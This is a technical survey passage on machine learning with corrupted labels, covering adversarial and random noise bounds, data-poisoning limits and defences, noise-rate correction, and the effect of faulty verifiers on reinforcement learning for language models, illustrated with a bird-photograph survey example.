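| Label-only noise | Randomized | η | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | η = 1/2 |

Any learner can guarantee an error of 1/2 by ignoring the data and tossing a coin for every photograph, so an error above 1/2 is unavoidable only for learners that must give fixed answers. For example, at a nasty-noise rate of 0.4, two targets can disagree about a photograph that makes up 80% of the distribution, and any fixed answer to it gives an error of 0.8 under one of them.

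For randomized hypotheses, each formula holds until it reaches 1/2, and the optimal error stays at 1/2 for higher noise rates. The entry for nasty noise at η = 0.4 is therefore 0.50, not the 0.60 that 3η/2 would give. The formulas for fixed answers reach an error of 1 at η = 1/2, where the adversary can make every label in the dataset meaningless. The lower bound for nasty noise requires a VC dimension d of at least 4 and falls short of 3η/2 by an amount on the order of 1/d, so the true limit may be lower for classes with a small VC dimension.

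The best probabilities depend on what the adversary can do. Suppose the bird x* makes up 30% of a dataset and two thirds of its labels are "male". If the adversary reverses labels at a rate of 0.2, the bird may really be female, and the hypothesis must predict "male" at most two thirds of the time to keep its error within 0.2. If the noise is malicious at a rate of 0.1, the bird may really be male and all the "female" labels false. The hypothesis must then predict "male" at least three quarters of the time to achieve the optimal error for that case. No hypothesis can meet both requirements, and Blanc uses an example of this kind to prove that no single algorithm is optimal against both malicious and label-only noise.

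### When the limit applies

The table's figures assume a class of rules and a distribution of inputs for which two candidate rules differ by exactly as much as the adversary can hide. In the survey, the adversary must reverse 200 labels to make the two rules tie, and reversing fewer does no harm. Once the rules tie, picking either one gives an error of 0.4 in the worst case, while tossing a coin for each phalarope gives 0.2. Raising the corruption rate from 0.2 to 0.4 does no further damage, because no two candidate rules differ on more than 40% of the photographs.

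Fixed answers are worse than randomized ones only if the data contain what Blanc calls heavy points, single inputs that appear over and over. The photograph x* is a heavy point. Phalaropes make up 40% of the survey, but each photograph of one is different, so none of these photographs is a heavy point. A learner can toss a coin once for every possible phalarope photograph and keep the result, for instance by computing it from the pixels. It then always gives the same photograph the same answer, but it is right about roughly half of all phalaropes whichever rule is correct, so its error is about 0.2. Blanc shows that this procedure, called randomized rounding, turns any randomized hypothesis into a fixed one with about the same error when there are no heavy points. Blanc adds that there is little reason in practice not to memorize the labels of heavy points, though this helps only if those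 labels are right.

The rounded hypothesis is neither of the rules that the learner started with. A learner restricted to its candidate rules, or random mixtures of them, can't always achieve the optimal error. Suppose a rare gull nests on exactly one of ten equally photographed islands, and each candidate rule names one island. At η = 0.1, an adversary can reverse every label from the right island, so that the gull appears to nest nowhere. A hypothesis that answers "no gull" everywhere has an error of 0.1, even though the gull is known to nest on one of the islands. Blanc calculates that any mixture of the ten candidate rules has an error of at least 0.18 for some choice of island.

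The argument also applies to whichever target is worse for the learner. A learner that always answers "male" at x* makes no error there if f₀ is correct. Someone who gave f₀ a probability of 0.9 would accept this answer, with an expected error of 0.1p. But that probability must come from knowledge about birds, because the data fit both targets equally well. If the two targets are equally likely, every possible answer has an expected error of p/2. Blanc uses the same idea in a proof for nasty noise, drawing the target at random and showing that every learner does badly on average, and therefore on at least one target.

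Another assumption is that the learner gives a single answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a dataset in which half the points are real and half are fakes drawn from a shifted copy of the same distribution. No method can identify the real half, but a list of two estimates can include a good one. This approach is called list-decodable learning.

Finally, the adversary can impose this limit on accuracy only if he can use wrong labels or remove examples. If he can only add correctly labelled photographs, the correct rule still fits the entire sample. Larsen and colleagues prove that any candidate rule that fits such a sample has an expected error on the order of d ln(n/d)/n, where n is the number of clean examples. This holds however many photographs the adversary adds, so the error shrinks towards zero as clean data accumulate, even if 99%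 of the sample is his. Some other methods can have much larger errors. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, which is nearly optimal on independent data, can have an error of 1/4 on a class of VC dimension 1 when the adversary adds only as many points as there are clean ones.

### Attacks on a single input

All these limits apply to accuracy averaged over the clean distribution. Some attackers, such as a company that wants a recommendation engine to favour its own product, care about only one input and can direct all their corruption at it.

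Suppose the photographs come from 1,000 equally common nest sites, each used by one bird, and nothing about one site helps to predict the sex of the bird at another. Each site supplies 0.1% of the photographs. An adversary can choose any site and reverse half of its labels, which alters 0.05% of the data. This raises the average error by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the learner can then predict the sex of that site's bird no better than if the training data had included no photographs of it.

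Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, work out which predictions a learner can still guarantee. Their learner gives each photograph a label and a corruption rate. The label is certain to be correct if the adversary has altered no more than that fraction of the examples and the correct rule is among the candidates. To find the rate for "male", the learner takes the rule that fits the data best among those that call this bird female. If that rule disagrees with 15% of the examples, the bird can be female only if at least 15% of the examples are corrupt, so "male" is guaranteed at any lower rate.

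A prediction is safe if every rule that fits the data well enough agrees on it. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee more, because wherever two such rules differ, an adversary could have produced the same data under either. The region where they differ can be large even when the average error is small. For each nest site, there is such a rule that differs from the correct one only on that site's photographs, which make up 0.1% of the total. Together these rules cover every site, so no photograph has a safe prediction.

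Earlier work on targeted attacks mostly certified that a limited attack could not have changed the prediction. This is weaker than certifying that the prediction is correct, because a learner that labels every bird female, whatever the training data, meets the guarantee but misclassifies every male.

### The lethal dose conjecture

The number of bad examples needed to spoil one prediction may depend on how hard that prediction is to learn. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets a given input right with a fixed probability, such as 0.9. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that an adversary facing a training set of N examples can reduce any learner to chance on that input with an average of N/n insertions and removals, up to a constant factor. A prediction that takes 1,000 examples to learn would then survive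 at most on the order of 100 bad examples among 100,000. The intuition is that a random 1,000 of these would contain one bad example on average.

The nest sites fit this relation. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples to see a particular site at all, and an adversary needs to alter on the order of one example in 1,000 to ruin what the learner learns about that site. Wang and colleagues prove the relation for tasks like this, in which the inputs have nothing in common. They also prove it for the much easier task of matching k clearly separate groups of inputs to k labels, where the learner needs on the order of k examples and the adversary needs to alter on the order of one in k.

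One argument for the general conjecture uses two distributions, U and V, that require different answers at the chosen input. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell U from V, and an adversary can make a sample of N examples from U look exactly like one from V by changing an average of δN of them. If U and V are hard to tell apart, the adversary therefore needs few changes to hide the difference.

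However, 1/δ is only a minimum, and a learner may need many more clean examples. Suppose the clean labels for some input are 51% "male" and 49% "female", and the task is to name the more common one. This takes several thousand clean labels. The conjecture then implies that a few hundred changes in a million, up to a constant factor, would defeat any method. But "male" leads by about 20,000 in a million labels, so the adversary has to reverse about 10,000 to defeat a majority vote. The discrepancy grows without limit as the split approaches 50:50, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture, as Wang and colleagues state it, therefore can't hold for every task. It is more plausible where a few relevant clean examples are enough to determine the answer.

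For tasks where it does hold, a known type of defence comes within a constant factor of the limit. It divides the N training examples into N/n separate parts of n examples each, trains a classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. Each bad example can affect only one vote, so the adversary has to corrupt a substantial share of the parts to change the result.

If a learner needs fewer examples, the training data can be split into more parts, which gives more protection. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the individual classifiers differently, mainly with better data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images. At similar accuracy, the number of bad examples that the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and more than tripled on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images.

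## When random errors can be averaged out

An adversary who wants two rules to fit the same data has to put wrong labels exactly where the rules disagree. A faulty program that reverses labels at random spreads its errors evenly across all kinds of photographs. With enough photographs of eiders and phalaropes, most of the labels in each group will be correct, and a learner can recover the correct rule from them. This works at any error rate below one half, although the learner needs many more photographs as the rate approaches one half.

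### Why the correct rule still fits best

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced random classification noise, in which every label has the same chance η of being wrong. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of past searches. Some searches miss contraband, and some innocent travellers carry contraband that someone else hid in their bags.

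Take a candidate rule that is wrong on a fraction e of clean examples. It disagrees with a training label in two cases. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. Altogether,

disagreement = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has e = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. As long as η is below 1/2, the noise multiplies the differences between the rules' error rates by 1 − 2η but doesn't change their ranking, so the correct rule still disagrees with the fewest labels. In the survey, the plumage rule has a clean error of 0.4. At η = 0.4, it disagrees with 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 48% of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 40%, which is why the two rules agreed with about 520 and 600 labels out of 1,000.

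At η = 1/2, every rule disagrees with half of the labels, and the data contain no information about which is correct. Above 1/2, the labels favour the exact opposite of the correct rule. The learner therefore has to know that most labels are right, but it doesn't have to know the rate itself. Angluin and Laird show that the smallest disagreement rate among the candidates is a good estimate of η. (The estimate depends on the errors being random. When the survey's annotators shared a misconception, the same method gave a rate of zero.)

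### The price in examples and computing time

In a sample of n examples, a rule's disagreement rate typically strays from its true value by an amount on the order of 1/√n. To detect a gap five times smaller, the learner needs 25 times as many examples. For N candidate rules, a target error ε and a permitted failure probability δ, Angluin and Laird's argument shows that

n = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

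examples are enough, where η may be any known upper bound on the rate that is itself below 1/2. Compared with clean data, the last factor multiplies the number of examples by 4 at η = 0.25, by 25 at η = 0.4, by 100 at η = 0.45 and by 2,500 at η = 0.49.

Laird had already found a better bound in his 1987 doctoral dissertation, with ε in place of ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends his result to infinite classes. The number of examples needed is then on the order of d/(ε(1 − 2η)²), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. A learner with a million candidate rules needs about 1,000 clean examples to be almost certain of 98% accuracy, and on the order of 25,000 if 40% of the labels are reversed at random.

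No amount of data can average out an adversary's errors. At a noise rate of η = 0.4, the best possible learner has an error of 0.33 under malicious noise, and 0.4 if the adversary can choose which labels to reverse. Angluin and Laird's comparison shows that a learner that must guarantee an error of 0.05 can tolerate malicious noise only at rates below 4.8%, but random label flips at any rate below 50%.

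Finding the best-fitting rule can still take too long. Angluin and Laird prove that the search is NP-complete even for rules that only list the features an input must have, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. For rules built from many short clauses, they give a fast algorithm that avoids the search by testing each clause separately and keeping those that rarely conflict with positive examples. Statistical query algorithms can also be adapted to random flips at any rate below 1/2, because the flips distort each of the averages they use in a predictable way. The best-known hard case is parity, where the label depends on whether an input has an odd or even number of certain features. With clean labels, a learner can find the relevant features by solving a system of linear equations. Wrong labels make the equations inconsistent, and no fast method is known for solving the problem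 with them.

Some fast and popular methods fail to average the errors out. One of the simplest gives each new photograph the label of the most similar photograph in the training set. It copies a single label each time, and that label is wrong with probability η however large the training set is. If it instead takes a vote among the hundred most similar photographs, and those all show the same kind of bird, it will be right about 97% of the time at η = 0.4.

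### More than two labels

With more than two labels, the correct one can be in the minority and still win. Suppose there are K classes and each label is wrong with probability η, with the errors divided equally among the other classes. The correct label then has a share of 1 − η, and each wrong label has η/(K − 1). The correct one stays ahead as long as

η < (K − 1)/K.

For ten classes the threshold is 90%, and for a thousand it is 99.9%.

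Suppose a program replaces 80% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits with digits drawn uniformly at random. One replacement in ten is correct, so the true digit gets 20% + 8% = 28% of the labels on its images, and each of the nine wrong digits gets 8%. Although 72% of the labels are wrong, a learner that finds the most common label for each kind of image will learn to read the digits. But if the wrong 72% of labels on images of a 3 are all "8", the learner will read every 3 as an 8, and more data will only make it more confident in that error.

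*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if errors are uniform and a method's estimates of the label frequencies at each input converge to the true ones as data accumulate, the method reaches the best possible accuracy for every η below (K − 1)/K. It needs no special treatment for noise and no knowledge of η. Some neural networks meet the convergence condition. In the paper's experiments, image classifiers lost accuracy very slowly until η came close to 90%. When every wrong label was the digit after the true one, the classifiers tolerated error rates up to 50%, where the wrong label becomes as common as the right one.

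The condition matters because many neural networks can memorise every label in their training data. Priebe and colleagues note that AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, tolerates uniform noise if training stops early enough but is otherwise highly susceptible to it. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study a network chosen at random from all those that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. They prove that it can still generalise, even if an adversary corrupted the labels. Their bound on its error is roughly the share of wrong labels multiplied by the network's width, so for a network 100 units wide, the bound is informative only if fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

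### A hundred random labels for each clean one

Experiments had shown the effect in neural networks some years before this theorem. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed number of correctly labelled images from standard image datasets and, for each one, added α images with random labels. They then tested the trained networks on clean data. Earlier studies had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which also reduces the number of correct labels.

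On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained with 100 random labels for each clean one (α = 100) reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, reached 40%. On CIFAR-10, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for each clean one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a network trained with five random labels for each clean one included the correct category among its five best guesses for 70% of images.

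Readers have disagreed about what these ratios mean. An early abstract by Rolnick and colleagues mentioned 100 "noisy examples" for each clean one, which some readers took to mean 100 wrong labels for every correct one. That ratio is impossible if the correct label is the most common of the ten, because there must then be fewer than nine wrong labels for each correct one. A later version of the abstract replaced "noisy" with "randomly-labeled". A tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, so at α = 100 about 11 labels in every 101 are correct, and each wrong digit has about 10. At α = 20, the correct digit has three labels in 21 and each wrong digit has two, which makes six wrong labels for each correct one. The result is still striking, but it is an instance of the threshold above.

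The amount of data the networks needed also fits the theory. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000, a factor of 23. The clean share of the data fell from 1/11 to 1/51, so if the required number of examples grows with the inverse square of that share, it should increase by a factor of (51/11)², or about 21.

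Neural networks learn by making small adjustments, each based on a batch of examples. Rolnick and colleagues propose that the adjustments due to random labels roughly cancel out within a batch, while those due to correct labels add up. In line with this, larger batches made the networks more tolerant of noise. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as α increased.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried making some wrong digits more common than others. With α = 20, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the correct one. In all these experiments, though, the chance of a wrong label depended at most on the digit, not on the individual image. They assumed that unreliable labels come from a random process and not from an adversary. They did not test errors concentrated on one style of handwriting, the way the annotators' errors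 in the survey were concentrated on phalaropes.

### Correcting for known flip rates

If the flip rates differ between classes, most of the labels in one class may be wrong. Suppose the survey has 500 male and 500 female birds, and the annotators mislabel 60% of the males but only 10% of the females. The correct rule disagrees with about 300 + 50 = 350 labels, while a rule that calls every bird female disagrees only with the roughly 200 + 50 = 250 labels that read "male". A learner that picks the best-fitting rule will choose the second and get half the birds wrong.

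A learner that knows the two rates can fix this by changing the penalties for mistakes. In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and three colleagues showed how to choose penalties whose average over the noise equals the ordinary penalty on the clean label. Write ρ(y) for the probability that a true label y is flipped, y′ for the other label, and ℓ(t, y) for the ordinary penalty for answering t when the label is y. The corrected penalty is

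ℓ*(t, y) = [(1 − ρ(y′)) ℓ(t, y) − ρ(y) ℓ(t, y′)] / (1 − ρ(y) − ρ(y′)).

In the example, the denominator is 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the ordinary penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the corrected penalty for answering "male" is −0.6/0.3 = −2 when the observed label is "male" and 0.4/0.3 = 4/3 when it is "female". For a male bird, the observed label is "male" with probability 0.4, so the average penalty is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 4/3 = 0. For a female bird, it is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 4/3 = 1. These averages equal the penalties that clean labels would give. Over the whole survey, the correct rule has a total penalty of about 0 and the rule that calls every bird female has about 500, so the learner chooses the correct rule.

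This works whenever the two rates add up to less than 1, even if one of them is above 1/2. It again needs more data, because the corrected penalties in the example range from −2 to 3 instead of from 0 to 1, so their average varies more from sample to sample. The required number of examples grows roughly as one over the square of the denominator, so this example needs about 11 times as many.

Brendan van Rooyen and Robert Williamson extended the method to any number of labels. They describe the corruption by a matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the true label i appears as j. If T has an inverse, multiplying the list of ordinary penalties by it gives the corrected penalties. If 72% of the 3s were labeled "8", a learner given that rate and the corresponding rates for the other digits could usually undo the damage, even though the wrong label is far more common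 than the right one. Their version also covers data in which some labels are missing or only narrow down the possibilities. It fails if two classes produce exactly the same mixture of observed labels, because the data then can't be used to distinguish them.

If both flip rates are below 1/2 and the bird's sex is always clear from the photograph, a learner with enough data doesn't need the correction, because the correct label is still the more common one for every photograph. If some photographs are ambiguous, unequal rates can make the less likely sex the more common label. Priebe and colleagues cite a classical result that an uncorrected learner's error can be up to 1 + 2|α − β|/(1 − 2 max(α, β)) times the unavoidable error, where α and β are the two flip rates. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the factor is 2.

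### Flip rates that depend on the input

Annotators are more likely to mislabel distant birds than near ones. The Massart noise model allows for this by giving each input x its own flip rate η(x). The learner doesn't know these rates, but none exceeds some bound η below 1/2.

The correct label is still the more common one at every input, so a wrong rule disagrees with more labels than the correct rule does. Each input x on which it errs adds 1 − 2η(x) to the difference, weighted by how common x is, where η(x) is the flip rate at x. If the highest permitted flip rate is η, the difference is at least e(1 − 2η) for a rule with clean error e. The best-fitting rule therefore needs no more examples to reach a given accuracy than it would if every label were flipped at rate η.

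Fast algorithms can learn linear threshold rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off, when every label is equally likely to be flipped. Learning them quickly is harder under Massart noise, where the flip rate can vary between inputs up to a limit η. In 2019, Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos found the first fast algorithm for Massart noise that works for every distribution of inputs, but it guarantees only that the learned rule disagrees with at most slightly more than a fraction η of the noisy labels. If 1% of the photographs have a flip rate of 0.4 and the rest have none, the correct rule disagrees with 0.4% of labels, while the guarantee allows about 40%. Rajai Nasser and Stefan Tiegel proved in 2022 that no fast statistical query algorithm can guarantee less than η.

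A rule that meets this guarantee by disagreeing with a fraction η of the noisy labels is wrong on at most η/(1 − η) of clean photographs, because wherever it is wrong, it disagrees with the noisy label at least 1 − η of the time. This bound equals the best error for fixed answers under malicious noise. At η = 0.4 it is 0.67, which is worse than guessing. However, if the inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian, fast algorithms can reach an arbitrarily small error.

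Without the cap on individual flip rates, a learner can settle on the wrong rule even with plenty of data. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, which make up 10% and 90% of the distribution. The first has a flip rate of 0.6 and the second 0.48, so the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is still less than half. A rule that is wrong about the first input disagrees with only 47.2% (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48). With enough data, a learner that picks the best-fitting rule will choose this one and be wrong 10% of the time.

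If the average flip rate is η, up to a fraction 2η of the inputs can have flip rates of 1/2 or more. The same 2η limit applies to fixed answers when an adversary reverses labels. Random, independent errors that average below 50% can therefore do as much harm as an adversary if they can concentrate on some inputs. Finding the best-fitting rule is also hardest in this setting, and no fast algorithm is known for most rich classes.

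### Examples of unequal reliability

Datasets often combine sources of different quality. Suppose the survey has 100 photographs labelled by experts, who make no mistakes, and 2,500 labelled by volunteers, who get each label wrong with probability η = 0.4. If the volunteers' errors are random, each of their labels carries about (1 − 2η)² = 0.04 times as much information as an expert's, so the 2,500 together are worth about another 100 expert labels. A learner that knows the error rates can give each label a suitable weight.

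Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study the case where chance still decides which examples are corrupt, with a different known probability for each, but an adversary decides what they become. Their task is to estimate an average, such as the mean weight of a bird, instead of learning a classifier. If the data lie within a distance r of zero, the smallest squared error that an estimator can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

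r² × min over t of [1/N(t) + t²],

where N(t) is the number of examples whose corruption rate is at most t. The first term shrinks as the estimator uses more examples, and the second grows as it accepts less reliable ones.

Suppose there are 100 perfect measurements and 2,500 that are each corrupt with probability 0.4. Using only the perfect ones gives an error of 1/100 = 0.01, while using all of them gives 1/2,600 + 0.16, or about 0.16. The best policy is therefore to discard the unreliable measurements, which make up 96% of the data. If their corruption rate were only 0.02, using everything would give an error of about 0.0008, so it would be better to keep them.

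For bounded data like these, the optimal estimator runs in nearly linear time. It also works if the known rates overestimate the true ones by at most a constant factor. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, Chaudhuri and colleagues determine the best possible squared error only to within a factor of √d.

### Wrong rewards for language models

The same questions arise in training language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, such as pieces of code, and an automatic checker (the verifier) gives each answer a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Checkers make mistakes, and so do the people who write their reference answers.

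Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a condition much like η < 1/2 in *Rate or Fate?*. Let J be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. When both kinds of mistake have the same probability η, J equals 1 − 2η, which is positive when η < 1/2. If J is positive, training drives the share of wrong answers towards zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. Wrong answers come to dominate if J is negative. In experiments with a small model that wrote Python programs, the direction changed at J = 0, as predicted.

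Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on programming problems. For each problem, with probability p, they reversed every test result for all the answers. This exactly reverses the learning signal from that problem, so the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p. The model scored 0.890 on clean tests when trained without noise. Its score fell by less than one percentage point at noise rates up to 20%, by two points at 30%, and substantially at 40%. The experiments were small, and the margin of error at 20% is consistent with a loss of nearly three points.

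At an error rate of 10%, reversing individual test results did more harm than reversing whole groups, even though the average reward for each answer was the same. The training method rescales rewards within each group, and errors that affect only some answers in a group distort the comparison between them. Plesner and colleagues drew fresh noise each time the model returned to a problem, so a correct reward could later offset a wrong one. They note that their controlled experiments do not cover a checker that always makes the same mistake.

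Zhu and Kang (2026) studied errors of that kind in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Research from 2025 had reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers to mathematics problems came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers and found that eight were correct. After a fuller check, they removed 16% of the dataset. Training on the remaining answers, which were actually incorrect, gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on correct answers, and no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format.

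The wrong answers in this dataset came from the same model that Zhu and Kang were training. The model easily reproduced them, and earned rewards 149% higher on average than it did with correct answers. Each problem kept the same wrong answer throughout training, so repeated passes over the data reinforced the same mistake. Zhu and Kang argue that randomly flipped rewards are generally unrealistic, because most checkers follow fixed rules.

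The harm from wrong answers also depends on a model's earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the reference answers for a varying share of the problems and found that the models least affected were those that had been trained on a lot of relevant material beforehand. A Llama model on mathematics and a Qwen model on graph puzzles did worse on new problems once half the answers were wrong. The Llama model's rewards during training were almost the same at every level of corruption, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers.

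To test the effect of human errors, Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them (62%). They corrected the mistakes and trained five models on both versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower when the models were trained on the original annotations. The models still learned something from the uncorrected data, but the mistakes did not average out.

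Correcting the rewards did not solve the problem. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, had adapted the method of corrected penalties to this kind of training, assuming that errors are independent and their rates are known. Zhu and Kang tried one version of it on mathematics problems with half the answers wrong. Even with the true error rates, it did no better overall than uncorrected training, and it gave no consistent improvement on the human errors in BIRD. A single pair of rates can't describe mistakes that depend on the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that wrong answers to an open question do not form a fixed list of classes, so a full matrix of rates is not available either. The correction would require knowing which questions people get wrong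 and what they answer instead.

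## Why no prior over corruptions is neutral

A learner that needs the flip rates but doesn't know them might try to estimate them from the corrupted labels. Suppose the survey has many similar photographs of distant birds, and 60% of their labels read "male". The birds may all be male, with 40% of the labels reversed, or all female, with 60% reversed. It is also possible that 60% of the birds are male and every label is correct. If q is the true share of males, and ρ(male) and ρ(female) are the flip rates for the two sexes, the labels reveal only that

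q(1 − ρ(male)) + (1 − q)ρ(female) = 0.6.

This is one equation with three unknowns. More photographs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 0.6, but many combinations of q and the flip rates would still fit it.

The usual solution is to assume that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. This assumption is already a prior, because it assigns zero probability to every corruption rule that makes half or more of the labels wrong. It is often sensible, but the reasons come from knowledge about annotators and not from the labels.

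A low average error rate doesn't determine how the errors are distributed either. If 10% of all labels are wrong, each label may independently have a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the majority of nine labels on the same photograph is right more than 99.9% of the time. But the annotators may instead mislabel the same tenth of the photographs every time, and extra labels won't correct those errors.

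### Estimating flip rates from corrupted labels

Extra knowledge about the clean data can make the flip rates identifiable, meaning that only one set of rates fits. The simplest example is an anchor point, an input whose true label is certain. If a photograph clearly shows a male and 30% of its labels read "female", the flip rate for that photograph is 30%. *Dual T* (2020) notes that corrupted data alone do not determine the flip rates, and that the anchor-point method works because it assumes that the rates are the same for every input in a class. Under that assumption, the rate for a clear photograph also applies to blurred photographs of the same class.

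*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives two conditions that make the rates identifiable without a known anchor. Let a be the fraction of photographs labelled "male" that show females, and b the fraction of those labelled "female" that show males. The first condition is that a + b < 1. The second, mutual irreducibility, is that neither sex's distribution of photographs can be written as a mixture that includes the other's. If photographs come in a few distinct kinds, this means that each sex has some kind of photograph that the other never has.

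Suppose the survey covers only eiders, and the photographs divide up as follows.

| | Bright bird | Drab bird | Too distant to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "male" | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Labelled "female" | 24% | 56% | 20% |

If no male is drab, every drab bird labelled "male" is a mislabelled female. Drab birds are seven times as common under the label "female" as under "male", so a/(1 − b) = 1/7. If no female is bright, the same reasoning gives b/(1 − a) = 24/72 = 1/3. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.3.

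The same table also fits a survey with no labelling errors, in which 8% of males are drab and 24% of females are bright. Many intermediate solutions fit too. Blanchard and colleagues show that assuming mutual irreducibility always selects the solution with the largest total error, a + b, and so attributes as much of the overlap as possible to annotator error. If some young males are drab, the estimate is too high. Without the condition a + b < 1, one could also exchange the sexes and set a = 0.9 and b = 0.7.

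No data could show that these conditions are false, because whenever the two rows of such a table differ, exactly one solution satisfies both conditions, whether or not it is the true one. Blanchard and colleagues give a reason to prefer this solution. They prove that a method must choose it if the method works for every such table, treats the two classes alike, responds continuously to changes in the error rates, and recovers the same clean classes after a little more mixing. These properties are attractive in a method, but they are not evidence about the annotators.

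*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still assumes that errors depend only on the true class, and that each label is more likely to appear on inputs of its own class than on inputs of any other. It notes that methods based on the first assumption have worked well in practice even where the error rate may vary between inputs, so that assumption can be a useful approximation.

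If the rates vary freely between inputs, each kind of photograph has its own equation with three unknowns. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, accept that the rates are then unidentifiable and assume that similar inputs have similar rates, based on evidence that people tend to put things that look alike in the same class. The misconception about bright birds satisfies this assumption, because it gives every eider a flip rate of zero and every phalarope a rate of one, but a rate of zero for every bird also satisfies it. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists other assumptions in use, such as that the rates are capped or depend on particular parts of an object.

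Several labels on the same input can help. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof by Liu and colleagues that three independent noisy labels are enough to identify the flip rates at an input, while two are not. With two labels, the frequencies of one "male" label and of two give two equations for three unknowns. A third label adds an equation for how often all three are "male". The proof requires informative labels, and those from three annotators who share the belief about bright birds are not informative. All three call a bright phalarope "male", so their agreement doesn't show whether they are right.

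### Two uniform priors

A uniform prior over corruptions may seem fair because the labels can't identify which corruption occurred. In a sample of 1,000 different photographs, a flip pattern specifies which labels are reversed, and the uniform prior gives each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns the same probability.

Choosing a pattern in this way is the same as tossing a fair coin for each label and reversing the label if the coin lands heads. Every set of observed labels then has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, whatever the correct labels are. By Bayes' rule, seeing the labels doesn't change the learner's beliefs about the correct rule, even if all the labels happen to be right. A prior meant to express ignorance about the corruption therefore amounts to certainty that the labels carry no information about the rule.

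If the designers limit the prior to patterns that reverse at most 400 labels and treat those as equally likely, learning looks easy. The prior then behaves much like random classification noise at a rate of 0.4. There are about 1.5 times as many patterns with exactly 400 reversals as with 399, and the count keeps falling as the number of reversals decreases, so fewer than one permitted pattern in 5,000 has 380 or fewer. Almost every permitted pattern therefore reverses close to 40% of the labels, and almost all of them spread the reversals evenly over the different kinds of photograph.

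The plumage rule fits at least as well as the correct rule only if a pattern reverses at least 200 of the 400 phalarope labels. Fewer than about one in ten million permitted patterns do this. A learner that picks the better-fitting rule has an error of 0.4 on those patterns and zero on the rest, so its expected error is below 0.0000001. Its worst-case error under the same limit of 400 reversals is still 0.4.

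The misconception about bright birds corresponds to one pattern, whose prior probability is below 10⁻²⁹⁰. Other errors with a simple explanation are also rare among the permitted patterns. There are only about 10¹⁴³ strings of up to 100 letters and spaces, so at most that many patterns have a description that short. Together they make up less than one part in 10¹⁴⁷ of the permitted patterns. Yet one would normally explain a human error with a short description like "they think bright birds are male".

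What counts as uniform also depends on the units. Suppose the designers think of corruption as something that happens to a whole species at once. Within the 40% limit, the annotators then either label everything correctly or mislabel all the phalaropes. A uniform prior gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, and the same learner's expected error rises to 0.2. Changing only the units has raised the probability of the harmful pattern from less than 10⁻²⁹⁰ to 1/2.

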